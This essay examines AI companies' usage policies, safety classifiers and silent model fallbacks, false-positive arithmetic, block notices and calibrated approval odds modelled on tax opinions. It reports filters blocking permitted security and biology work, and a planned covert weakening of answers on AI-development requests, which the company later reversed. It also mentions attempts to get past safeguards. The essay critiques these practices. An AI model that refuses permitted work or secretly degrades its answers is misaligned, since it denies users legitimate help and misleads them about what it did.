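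OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched health products despite the cautions about health uses in their terms. OpenAI stated in its service terms that its services were "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". On January 7, 2026, it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. One of its executives promoted the chatbot's ability to consider a user's entire medical history, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), while the company maintained that it couldn't replace a doctor. Anthropic classed healthcare in its terms as a high-risk use that needs human oversight and disclosure. It announced Claude for Healthcare four days after OpenAI's launch. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* explains that both products let people connect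 their medical records.

These products don't strictly contradict the terms, because a chatbot can explain a blood test without diagnosing anyone, and Anthropic's terms allow healthcare uses under certain conditions. But a small developer needs help telling explanation from diagnosis. If OpenAI's own product tells a user that her iron is low and suggests questions for her doctor, a developer may conclude either that a similar app is acceptable or that OpenAI allows itself more than it allows others.

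Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including research on sensitive subjects. Universities already run ethics committees, so the addendum would replace some of the guesswork with a test they know how to apply. Evidence of abandoned projects would strengthen the case for it. The researchers analyzed documents and acknowledge that they still need to interview the people affected, so we don't know how many studies the terms have prevented.

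### Is the vagueness deliberate?

A vague policy doesn't prove that a company wants to keep people guessing. Facebook's Monika Bickert cited the fear of workarounds when she defended secrecy in 2017, but OpenAI doesn't give that reason for vague wording in its policies or its 2022 account of what it had learned. Some of its statements suggest that it wanted to be clear. In 2022 it wanted safety requirements that were "clearly communicated to developers", and it treated the lack of clear policies as a problem for enforcement. When it banned adult content in 2021, it explained that its filters weren't good enough. These statements are direct evidence of intent, though a company that sells to developers has an obvious motive to say it values clarity.

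OpenAI deliberately keeps some discretion by using a standard instead of a rule. In its current policy, it reserves the right to withhold access wherever it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. But a company may want this freedom to deal with cases it hasn't foreseen, rather than to scare developers away from permitted uses.

The effort of revising rules and the speed at which products change explain much of the rest. OpenAI's changelog lists nine revisions between February 2021 and November 2022, when the company set requirements for particular kinds of app, and only five in the four years since. Korobkin's point about outdated rules applies to the limit of 150 tokens, which made little sense once OpenAI was offering a general chatbot to the public, whereas a broad ban on fraud doesn't need revising when a new model comes out.

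Lawyers also have a reason to write broadly, because broad wording helps protect the developer legally whether or not anyone is trying to game the policy. Klyman examined the policies of 30 AI developers and found 127 different restrictions. Individual policies ranged from 6 restrictions, at the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, to 69 at Anthropic. All 30 prohibited generating illegal content. Klyman observes that such catch-all terms make a policy "more malleable", and that acceptable use policies shift responsibility for harm from the developer to the user. FindLaw interpreted OpenAI's October 2025 changes as an attempt to strengthen its legal protection.

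Some wording may have no strategy behind it, so it is easy to read too much into a single phrase. A commenter in the forum thread *ChatGPT's usage terms now forbid it from giving legal and medical advice* guessed that a junior employee in the legal department might have written the disputed line without senior executives knowing.

OpenAI's mix of exact and vague wording is also hard to explain as a plan to prevent gaming. Its most exact terms are for rival AI developers, who have the money, skill and motive to look for loopholes. If OpenAI were using vagueness to prevent gaming, those terms should be among its vaguest. It may have wanted to close loopholes one by one, or to reassure ordinary business customers that they could still test and compare models. Courts may not give the extra detail much force. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*,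 doubt that AI companies' terms are generally enforceable and think that restrictions on competitors are even weaker than those on harmful uses. At that time, no company had done more to enforce its terms than suspend accounts.

How a company responds to developers' questions is better evidence of its intent than the wording of its policy. A company that lacks the resources to write down every case can still answer individual developers or publish a few examples, as AI21 did. OpenAI answered developers individually until 2022. In its current policy, it lists the factors it considers before granting an exception but doesn't explain how to apply for one or how often it grants them.

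## What happens when a filter, not the written rule, draws the line?

A developer can follow a usage policy exactly and still be refused by the model. AI companies run classifiers on incoming requests, and a classifier decides within moments, without reviewing an application or checking who owns a website. For most users, the classifier's hidden cut-off matters more day to day than the policy's wording.

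A classifier scores the exchange for signs of a dangerous subject. If the score is low enough, the model answers. Otherwise the service refuses or passes the request to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The classifier can also stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A user can therefore trigger a fallback to a weaker model with text she never typed. She sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until she switches back. If she has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and she decides what to do.

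### Most alarms can be false

Wherever a company sets a filter's cut-off, the filter will miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The filter handles about 99% of all requests correctly, but only about 9% of the requests it flags are harmful, so a user it blocks has probably asked for something harmless.

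A looser cut-off might catch 80% of the harmful requests and flag only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Out of 100,000 requests | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 999 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 44% |

The strict cut-off blocks 899 more harmless requests in order to catch 15 more harmful ones, or about 60 harmless requests for each harmful one. It is the better choice only if missing a harmful request does more than about 60 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That seems likely for help with a biological weapon and unlikely for a rude joke.

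False alarms also affect some kinds of requests more than others. Someone asking for a recipe will rarely sound like an attacker. If security work made up 2% of the harmless requests in this example and accounted for all the false alarms, the strict filter would block half of that work, even though it blocked only 1% of harmless requests overall.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards to be cautious. It reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure doesn't measure how many flags were mistakes. But if 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard and 1 session in 1,000 was harmful, at most 2% of the flagged sessions could have been harmful.

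There is some evidence of what this caution achieved. One of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defenses. Longer tasks are harder to protect, and the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a general way around the safeguards in a short initial test.

Anthropic was most cautious in biology, where it initially blocked almost every query. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from and retrained it. In testing, the new classifier caused about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The change mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

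Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous material. If so, most of the original blocks prevented little harm. But the announcement doesn't include figures for harmful requests missed before and after the change, so we can't calculate how much safety Anthropic gave up, if any.

### Permitted but blocked

Anthropic's current usage policy exempts security research on a user's own systems. It took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents. But five weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work".

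Much of this gap is intentional. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, divided blocked work into two categories. One was work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. The other was "high risk dual use", which included exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools. Anthropic acknowledged that dual-use work has legitimate defensive purposes but blocked it by default. The filter therefore applies a broader rule than the policy does, and can block a permitted request even when it works as intended.

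This makes "false positive" an ambiguous measure. In its account of the biology safeguards, Anthropic uses the term for cases where a classifier flags content outside the area it is supposed to cover. Virology is inside that area, so a filter that blocks a virologist working on a vaccine does what Anthropic designed it to do. By this definition the block is not a false positive, even though she has broken no rule. A company could therefore report a falling rate of false positives while blocking her just as often.

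The policy also depends on whether a project belongs to the user, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that a filter can't determine this. If the four-person firm asks a model to confirm a flaw in a customer's website, its request may be identical to an intruder's. Better training can't help a classifier distinguish identical messages, so Anthropic needs other information, such as the results of identity checks in its Cyber Verification Program.

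Anthropic tells general users that they can still review code, patch known issues and sort through security alerts without joining the program. The limits are tighter on its stronger models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and tells users to expect high fallback rates, even though the model can help with routine security tasks.

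### Two developers' experiences

In techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 19, 2026), a senior product engineer described asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own project. It found a problem that could be fixed in one line, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished it with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download.

Fixing a simple flaw in one's own code is close to the work that Anthropic says general users can do, so this block looks like a mistake. But the engineer also complained that Claude wouldn't help him test whether published exploits would work against his services. Anthropic blocks that work on purpose, so a more accurate filter might have let him finish the fix but would still have stopped him from testing the exploits.

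Cornelißen reports that the post received over 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, but treats it as a single experience and notes that the engineer didn't say which Claude model he was using. The votes are evidence that many readers cared about the subject, but not of how often such blocks happen.

Sebastian van de Meer, a German blogger who does security research, was more sympathetic. His *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reproduces the notice that interrupted him on September 26. It said that Opus 5.5's safeguards had flagged the session, that they sometimes flag work unrelated to security, and that Opus 4.8 was answering instead. The only detail about his own case was the word "cyber" in square brackets. He hadn't planned to do anything offensive and could only guess that the classifier had reacted to something else the model had read. He had run into the safeguards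 before, while tracking down a software crash.

He still thought the safeguard was right, because the knowledge he uses to find and report a flaw would also help somebody exploit it. He applied to the verification program that day. The engineer objected to the program's demands, including the wait for a decision and the request for a passport or other identity document, and switched to another model.

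If many honest developers do the same, the filter will protect fewer systems and Anthropic will learn less about its mistakes. The engineer argued that the filter hinders only honest people, since criminals can use unfiltered models too. That argument is weaker when the unfiltered models are less capable than the filtered one. Criminals limited to a weaker model may do less damage, although defenders limited to it will also find fewer flaws.

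### The limit that Fable 5's users couldn't see

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever the model fell back to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback would apply to requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. That is probably true for someone who wants a protein explained, but less clearly so for someone who chose Fable because Opus had already failed at the task.

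But Anthropic had another safeguard, which it described only in the model's 319-page system card, a document about the model's capabilities and risks. This one covered requests about developing the most advanced AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. According to the passage Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic would make Fable's own answers less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, rather than fall back to another model, and the change would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

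Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported immediate complaints from both the company's critics and AI safety experts who usually agreed with it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Critics thought a tool should either do what the user asks or tell her that it won't.

Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. That justifies limiting the answers, but not necessarily hiding the limit. Within about a day of the launch, the company said it would make the safeguard visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Its help page now lists AI development among the subjects on which Fable visibly falls back.

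A hidden limit can harm an honest user much more than a refusal. An engineer who gets a deliberately weakened answer about training software might spend three days looking for a fault in her own code, whereas a refusal would have sent her to another model in a few seconds. Hidden limits also make users doubt answers that nobody has weakened. The safeguard affected only about 3 requests in 10,000, but anyone who worked on AI and got a poor answer from Fable could have wondered whether the safeguard had weakened it.

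Even Anthropic's ordinary fallbacks were more obvious to some people than to others. Developers who built on the models received a refusal unless they had turned fallback on. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for those developers, describes what happened when the model was sending its answer piece by piece. If a classifier stopped the request before any text had arrived, the answer began with the older model's text, and nothing in the stream marked the switch. The usage record still listed both models, so a developer who checked it could identify every fallback, but her customers would find out only if she told them.

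### How OpenAI changed its rerouting

OpenAI also sent requests flagged as suspicious to a weaker model in Codex, its coding tool. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer said that the tool had worked normally on February 12 until it became much slower and felt different. Only after turning on logging did the customer find that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. A bug seems to have caused some of the flags that month.

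According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, by the end of April OpenAI was showing a notice inside the product as well as recording the model's name in the logs. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all of that account's requests until the user resolved the matter through the Trusted Access program or the restriction ended. Vaughan also reports dozens of complaints in the tool's public code repository about false positives. We can't calculate an error rate from these complaints without also knowing how many harmless requests went through.

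OpenAI introduced a different procedure with GPT-5.6. When a request looks risky, the user sees a message that additional safety checks are running, then either gets the answer or is told that OpenAI can't show it. While waiting, the user may be able to choose a faster, less capable model, but OpenAI says it will "not silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only that control, but it removes the surprise that the Codex customer had complained about.

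A further check can remove many false alarms. Suppose OpenAI ran one on the 1,094 requests that the strict filter flagged in the earlier example, and the check cleared 90% of the harmless requests and stopped 95% of the harmful ones. About 100 harmless and 90 harmful requests would remain blocked, so 47% of the blocks would be right instead of 9%. Missed harmful requests would rise from 5 to about 10. This calculation assumes that the further check doesn't tend to repeat the filter's mistakes, but it might if OpenAI had trained both on similar examples.

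Honest users now mainly face delays. After a lot of activity that looks risky, OpenAI may run the additional checks on every request from an account, including those unrelated to security or biology. A security tester may therefore have to wait even for help with an invoice. The extra checks are temporary, but more activity of the same kind can extend them.

The consequences can be greater for companies that build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if suspicious traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to its more capable models. Requests will then return the error code "cyber_policy". If a company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, everyone in the organization may lose access. So one customer's behavior could interrupt the four-person firm's service to all its other customers for up to seven days, unless an appeal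 succeeds. OpenAI says that only a small portion of traffic should be affected and that it may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

### What a block notice reveals

Reddit moderators can explain a removal in a sentence, and an AI filter's notice could do the same. The notices in these cases differ a lot in how much they help an honest user.

| What the company reveals | Example | What an honest user can do with it |
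|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fable 5's original limit on AI development | She can't tell a safeguard from a bad answer |
| A category | "Cyber", in van de Meer's notice | She can stop looking for a technical fault, then choose another model or apply for access |
| A reason | "A file in this session contains attack code" (invented) | She can recognize a misunderstanding and report it accurately |
| A score | "0.97, with a cut-off of 0.90" (invented) | She can judge how close the case was, if she knows what the numbers mean |

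Most users probably benefit more from learning that a safeguard has acted than from any further detail. If the engineer with the weakened answer costs her firm $800 a day, a one-word notice would have saved three days of her work, or $2,400. She could also use the category to work out which access program to look for.

A reason would have helped van de Meer more than the category did. He could have checked whether the classifier had reacted to his question or to a file, and if the classifier was wrong, Anthropic would have received a better report. With a reason, users can also tell whether they have met an error or a deliberate restriction. The engineer who turned to GLM had to work that out for himself.

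But a sentence of explanation can add nothing, or even mislead. The notice in Bricken and colleagues' example contains a category and an explanation that mostly repeats it. The explanation is that the developer's request triggered restrictions on "violative cyber content" and that Anthropic blocked it under the usage policy. She could easily conclude that she had broken the policy, although Anthropic says a block doesn't establish that. The category and explanation may also be missing.

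People who appeal may not get a reason either. In the OpenAI forum thread *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user disputed the warning. A reply signed "Mark G." suggested that an HTML and CSS editor the user had built might have resembled misuse. It recommended an appeal but cautioned that details of the detection might not be available.

Users would probably misread a score, even though it looks like the most informative notice. Someone who sees 0.97 may think there is a 97% chance that she has done something wrong. In the earlier example, a flag was right only about 9% of the time, because harmful requests were rare. Unless the company has checked its scores against what users turned out to be doing, the number mainly ranks requests by how suspicious they look.

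More detail also helps people who want to get harmful requests through, so a company has reason to reveal less where the possible damage is greater.

Charging for blocked requests is another way to discourage repeated attempts. Anthropic says in its help page on Opus 5 that it charges for some requests it blocks before the model answers, to "disrupt coordinated attacks" on its safeguards. It does this for biology, distillation and AI development, where it says its false positive rates are lowest, but not for cybersecurity. This implies that its cybersecurity filter has a higher false positive rate than the others, though Anthropic doesn't give the rates. At Fable 5's launch price, a blocked biology request with 50,000 tokens of input would cost 50 cents. A biologist blocked once by mistake would lose little, but somebody who made 10,000 attempts would pay $5,000.

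## What would odds for a borderline case look like, and could they be trusted?

American tax advisers already grade doubtful cases by likelihood. If the law is unclear about a deduction, a client can pay for a written opinion, which typically ends with a set phrase for how likely the client would be to win if the IRS challenged the claim. UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists five grades, from "reasonable basis" up to "will". Advisers also use two lower grades.

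| Grade | Usual figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 10% to 20% | Custom |
| Reasonable basis | 20% to 33% | Custom |
| Realistic possibility of success | About 33% | Custom |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Custom |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Regulations |
| Should | About 60% | Custom |
| Will | Nearly certain | Custom |

Most of the customary figures come from Wood LLP's *How Tax Opinions Help* and from Logue (2007), in *Optimal Tax Compliance and Penalties When the Law is Uncertain*. The current regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, give a number only for "more likely than not". They place substantial authority between "more likely than not" and reasonable basis. Logue points out that the customary 40% appears nowhere in the tax code or the regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines reasonable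 basis only in words, as "significantly higher than not frivolous".

Penalties depend on these grades. Suppose a taxpayer saves $100,000 with a doubtful claim and later loses in court. She owes the $100,000 and interest whatever her adviser told her. If the shortfall counts as substantial, she generally also owes a 20% penalty, or $20,000. She avoids the penalty if she had substantial authority for the claim, or if she had a reasonable basis and disclosed the claim to the IRS. By the customary figures, she would therefore avoid it on an undisclosed claim with a 40% chance of success or a disclosed one with a 20% chance.

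The rules are stricter for tax shelters. Disclosure doesn't help there, and an individual must also have reasonably believed that the position was more likely than not correct. According to *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers*, she can show this by relying in good faith on a professional's opinion that unambiguously reaches that conclusion. Smith notes in *Tax opinion confidence levels* that the grades below "should" correspond to protections from penalties, but "should" itself isn't directly related to the code or regulations. A client who pays for a "should" opinion presumably wants reassurance or needs to satisfy someone else in the deal.

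When tax advisers estimate the chance that a position would hold up, they must ignore the chance that the return won't be audited. If the IRS audits 5% of similar returns and would win 60% of the challenges, the taxpayer has only a 3% chance of having to pay, but her adviser must still grade the position at 40%. An AI company that published odds would likewise need to exclude the chance that a plan goes unnoticed. "80% of plans like yours are approved" should mean that reviewers approve 80% of such plans after reading them.

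### What the scores in AI tools measure

AI companies already give developers ratings that look like odds. Google's *Safety settings* describes filters for its Gemini models that rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. Developers choose the level at which the filters block content in each category, such as harassment or hate speech. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but Google always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children.

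Whether the filter blocks content rated "medium" depends on the threshold the developer has chosen, so the rating isn't a medium chance of refusal. The filter will certainly block the content if she has chosen to block medium and above, and will certainly let it through if she has chosen to block only high. The rating also doesn't measure how severe the harm would be. Google's example is that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would think the second more severe.

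The difference is even clearer on Google's cloud platform, where filters score probability and severity separately, each from 0 to 1. A sample response in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* shows a blocked text with a 0.95 probability of being dangerous content and a severity of 0.43. By default, the platform's interface for developers blocks content if either score reaches the chosen level. A text with a low probability of being harmful is therefore still certain to be blocked if its severity score is high enough.

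OpenAI's moderation tool scores content from 0 to 1 in each of several categories. OpenAI describes each score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. In its example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, but a film review site might still allow it. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

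Developers have had trouble working out what these scores mean. A post in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes OpenAI's earlier warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", but Mozilla.ai's documentation page *openai moderation* calls them both probabilities and calibrated. In another thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user complains that OpenAI doesn't publish its cut-offs for flagging content, and says they are not 0.50.

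| Number | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial authority", or 40% | Whether the taxpayer would win if challenged | Whether anyone will challenge her |
| "Medium" from a Gemini filter | Whether the content is unsafe | How severe the harm is, and where the developer set the cut-off |
| 0.8 from OpenAI's tool | Whether the content belongs in a category | Whether the developer's policy allows it |
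| 80% in calibrated guidance | Whether the gatekeeper will approve the plan | Whether approving it is wise |

### Checking the odds against the record

To test calibrated guidance, a gatekeeper groups past cases by the odds it stated and compares those odds with the share it approved in each group. Suppose it told 200 applicants they had an 80% chance of approval and later approved 156 of them, or 78%. Even if the true chance was exactly 80%, the share approved would often be two or three points off by luck, so this result gives no reason to distrust the odds.

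The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines all the cases into one number. For each case, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Each of the 156 approvals contributes (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each of the 44 refusals contributes (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. The total is 34.4, and dividing by 200 gives 0.172. If the gatekeeper's estimate had been 78%, the score would have been 0.1716, so the two-point error raised the score by only 0.0004.

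Suppose the same gatekeeper also gave 100 applicants odds of 50% and another 100 odds of 20%.

| Stated odds | Cases | Approved | Share approved | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 156 | 78% | 0.172 |
| 50% | 100 | 61 | 61% | 0.250 |
| 20% | 100 | 19 | 19% | 0.154 |
| All | 400 | 236 | 59% | 0.187 |

The gatekeeper was probably too pessimistic about the plans in the middle group. If the true chance were 50%, luck alone would produce a gap of 11 points or more only about one time in thirty.

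A gatekeeper could get a perfect match between odds and outcomes by telling all 400 applicants that they had a 59% chance, but this would tell them nothing about their own plans. Readers could detect this from the Brier score, which would worsen from 0.187 to 0.242, so a gatekeeper should publish the score alongside the comparison.

The record can also mislead if the odds affect which cases enter it. Applicants who see 20% may give up, and then nobody learns whether reviewers would have approved them. The gatekeeper could offer free reviews to a random sample of these applicants, including some who had decided not to build. It should also hide the odds from reviewers to avoid influencing their decisions.

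Tax opinions would be hard to test in this way. The IRS audits few returns, and the disputes that reach a court are unlikely to be typical. Advisers are also under pressure to sound confident. Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* observes that no client is as happy with a "reasonable basis" opinion as with a "should" opinion. An AI company would have a decision for every application it reviewed, so its forecasts would be much easier to check.

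AI models could produce the forecasts, but their stated confidence needs correcting first. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. Among the five that Hu ranked, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ran from about 13 to 37 percentage points. Rescaling each model's confidence by a single factor made the gap 2.8 to 6 times smaller without changing any decisions.

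This is encouraging because a gatekeeper with a good record of past decisions could make the same correction with little effort. But an average can hide large errors. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items but off by 73 points on harmless ones, most of which it flagged. The ranked model with the smallest overall gap missed 54% of the harmful items. The models were small, and about half of Hu's items were harmful, a much larger share than most companies see, so the corrections would not apply directly to their systems.

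Past decisions may also help calibrate the odds. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that giving a model precedents reduced the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 12.2 to 5.4 points in one comparison. But confidence still often failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and an applicant with an unusual plan needs that distinction most.

### What the odds are worth to a developer

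Suppose the four-person firm's security tool costs $60,000 to build instead of $30,000, and still brings in $100,000 if the AI company approves it. The firm now needs at least a 60% chance of approval to break even. Suppose also that 100 firms are in this position, and the company would approve 50 of their tools. If the firms know only that half of these tools would be approved, each expects to lose $10,000 by building, so nobody builds and the company never sees the 50 tools it would have approved.

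Now suppose the company can sort the plans into two equal groups, one with an 80% chance of approval and the other with a 20% chance. Firms in the first group expect to gain $20,000 each, so all 50 build, and the company approves 40 of their tools. Firms in the second group would lose $40,000 each on average, so they don't build. The total gain is $1 million, although the company hasn't changed its policy or approved any plan it would previously have refused.

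The gain shrinks if firms can change groups without changing their tools. Suppose the company sorts plans by their descriptions because it approves most of those described as training exercises. Some firms with weak plans then rewrite their descriptions, see the better odds and build. The reviewers look at the tools themselves, so these firms still have only a 20% chance of approval.

| Weak plans rewritten | Plans in the better group | Approved | True rate | Total gain |
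|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 80% | $1,000,000 |
| 10 | 60 | 42 | 70% | $600,000 |
| 20 | 70 | 44 | 63% | $200,000 |
| 25 | 75 | 45 | 60% | $0 |

At first, the firms that rewrite their plans bear the whole loss, because the strong plans still have an 80% chance. But an honest company has to lower the published odds as rewritten weak plans join the group. Once firms have rewritten more than 25 weak plans, the odds fall below 60% and nobody builds, including the 50 firms with strong plans. If the company kept publishing 80%, the strong firms would keep building, but the firms that rewrote weak plans would lose more than the strong firms gained.

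The public is worse off if the new description also fools the reviewers. The rewritten plans then do have an 80% chance of approval, so the odds remain calibrated. Out of ten rewritten plans, the company approves eight instead of two, so it lets through six tools that a better-informed reviewer would have refused. A calibration test can't detect this because it compares the odds with the company's decisions, not with the harm that follows. The company would have to check separately whether the approved tools caused harm.

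As with any published test, both problems are smaller if firms can change groups only by making their tools safer.

### Too few cases, and a policy that moves

A company can state precise odds only if it has seen enough similar plans. If it has approved 16 out of 20, its best estimate of the chance of approval is 80%, but the true chance could reasonably be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A firm that needs a 60% chance to break even can't be sure building is worthwhile. With 160 approvals out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%, so the firm can go ahead.

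Borderline plans are often unusual, so the company may never see 200 of one kind. It can put them in broader groups, but the odds are then less informative about any one plan. Tax advisers weigh the authorities on each side instead of counting similar cases, and the regulations accept that a well-reasoned reading of the statute alone can give a position substantial authority. An experienced reviewer could likewise estimate the odds for a plan unlike any other. Her forecasts could still be tested as a set, since about 80% of the plans she rated at 80% should win approval, even if they had nothing else in common.

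Old cases also become less relevant when the policy changes. If the AI company approved 156 of 200 plans last year and its new policy would ban a quarter of those 156, only 117 would pass now. The approval rate drops from 78% to 58.5%, which is just too low for the firm to build.

The model that does the scoring can also change. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation tool and warns developers that policies relying on its scores may need recalibration. Google Cloud instead keeps the configurable filter unchanged for each released version of a model, so a developer who stays on that version can keep using old measurements. The monitoring system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) sends a random sample of items to human reviewers every day and is retested periodically, partly to catch changes in policy. A gatekeeper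 could use a similar sample to check whether its published odds are still accurate.

In tax law, a later court decision doesn't expose a taxpayer to the penalty if substantial authority for her position existed either when she filed the return or on the last day of the tax year. An AI company could similarly put an expiry date on its odds and judge plans submitted before that date under the old policy. It would probably want an exception for newly discovered dangers, which would make the odds a little less dependable.

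### Reviewers who read the same policy differently

Odds can be calibrated even when reviewers disagree. If an AI company assigns each plan to a random reviewer, and seven in ten reviewers would approve a certain plan, then its odds of approval are 70%. But the decision still depends on which reviewer gets the plan, and a company that knows this has a reason to clarify its policy as well as publish the odds.

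The odds also depend on the procedure, so changing it can make the old odds wrong even if the policy stays the same. If the company switched to a majority vote of three independent reviewers, the same plan's chance would rise from 70% to 78%, and a plan with a 30% chance would drop to 22%.

AI models increasingly do this kind of reviewing, and they disagree about what written policies mean. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five openly available models on 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic had published for Claude. The models judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, they failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. That share exceeded 85% for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's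 benefit".

Unanimity among five models is hard to reach. If each model independently departed from the usual answer only 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in half the cases. Many of the rules were also much vaguer than a typical usage policy, so these figures probably overstate how much models would disagree about malware, for example.

The disagreement in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) is easier to translate into odds. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave three leading models of the time OpenAI's full specification for how its models should behave and asked them to judge 5,000 responses.

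| Judge | Responses flagged as non-compliant or ambiguous | Responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| o3 | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 63.5% |

If passing meant approval, a developer who needed a 60% chance of it would build if the reviewer were o3 and give up if the reviewer were Claude. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers generated the scenarios to force conflicts between values, so ordinary requests should cause less disagreement.

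Most of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues examined came from different readings of the specification, not from carelessness. In one, a parent wanted a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. The response omitted both, and o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, while Claude objected that leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate. No judge was consistently stricter across all kinds of cases, so a company couldn't fix the problem by adjusting for one model's strictness.

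Even a single model's classifications can change when its instructions are reworded. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), researchers had one judge model classify about 2.5 million outputs under each of three differently worded sets of instructions. The model gave the same answer all three times for 75.1% of the outputs.

Clearer rules do reduce disagreement. He and colleagues rewrote five of the rules and measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all readings give the same answer, to 1, when they split evenly. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered average disagreement from 0.413 to 0.033. The test used one model applying 12 methods of legal interpretation, so it doesn't show how closely five separate models would have agreed.

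Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, went much further. At Cisco, which sells AI security products, they wrote long definitions for categories of harmful content, with rulings on edge cases. The definition of harassment runs to over 300 lines. The long definitions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph definitions. Using the long definition of non-violent crime, three models disagreed on 84 conversations per 1,000, while three people disagreed on 301. Berlin and Swanda think people can't keep so much detail in mind and fall back on intuition.

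But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which requirements in regulations an automated checker could verify. On the text of the EU AI Act, more detailed instructions reduced the share of contested answers by 30.9 percentage points, but the models tended to converge on wrong answers. Replacing the eight worked examples in the instructions with eight equally correct ones raised accuracy from 57.7% to 75.9%. An AI company that made its instructions more detailed could therefore publish odds that very reliably predict decisions it would regret.

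### Words that hide the number

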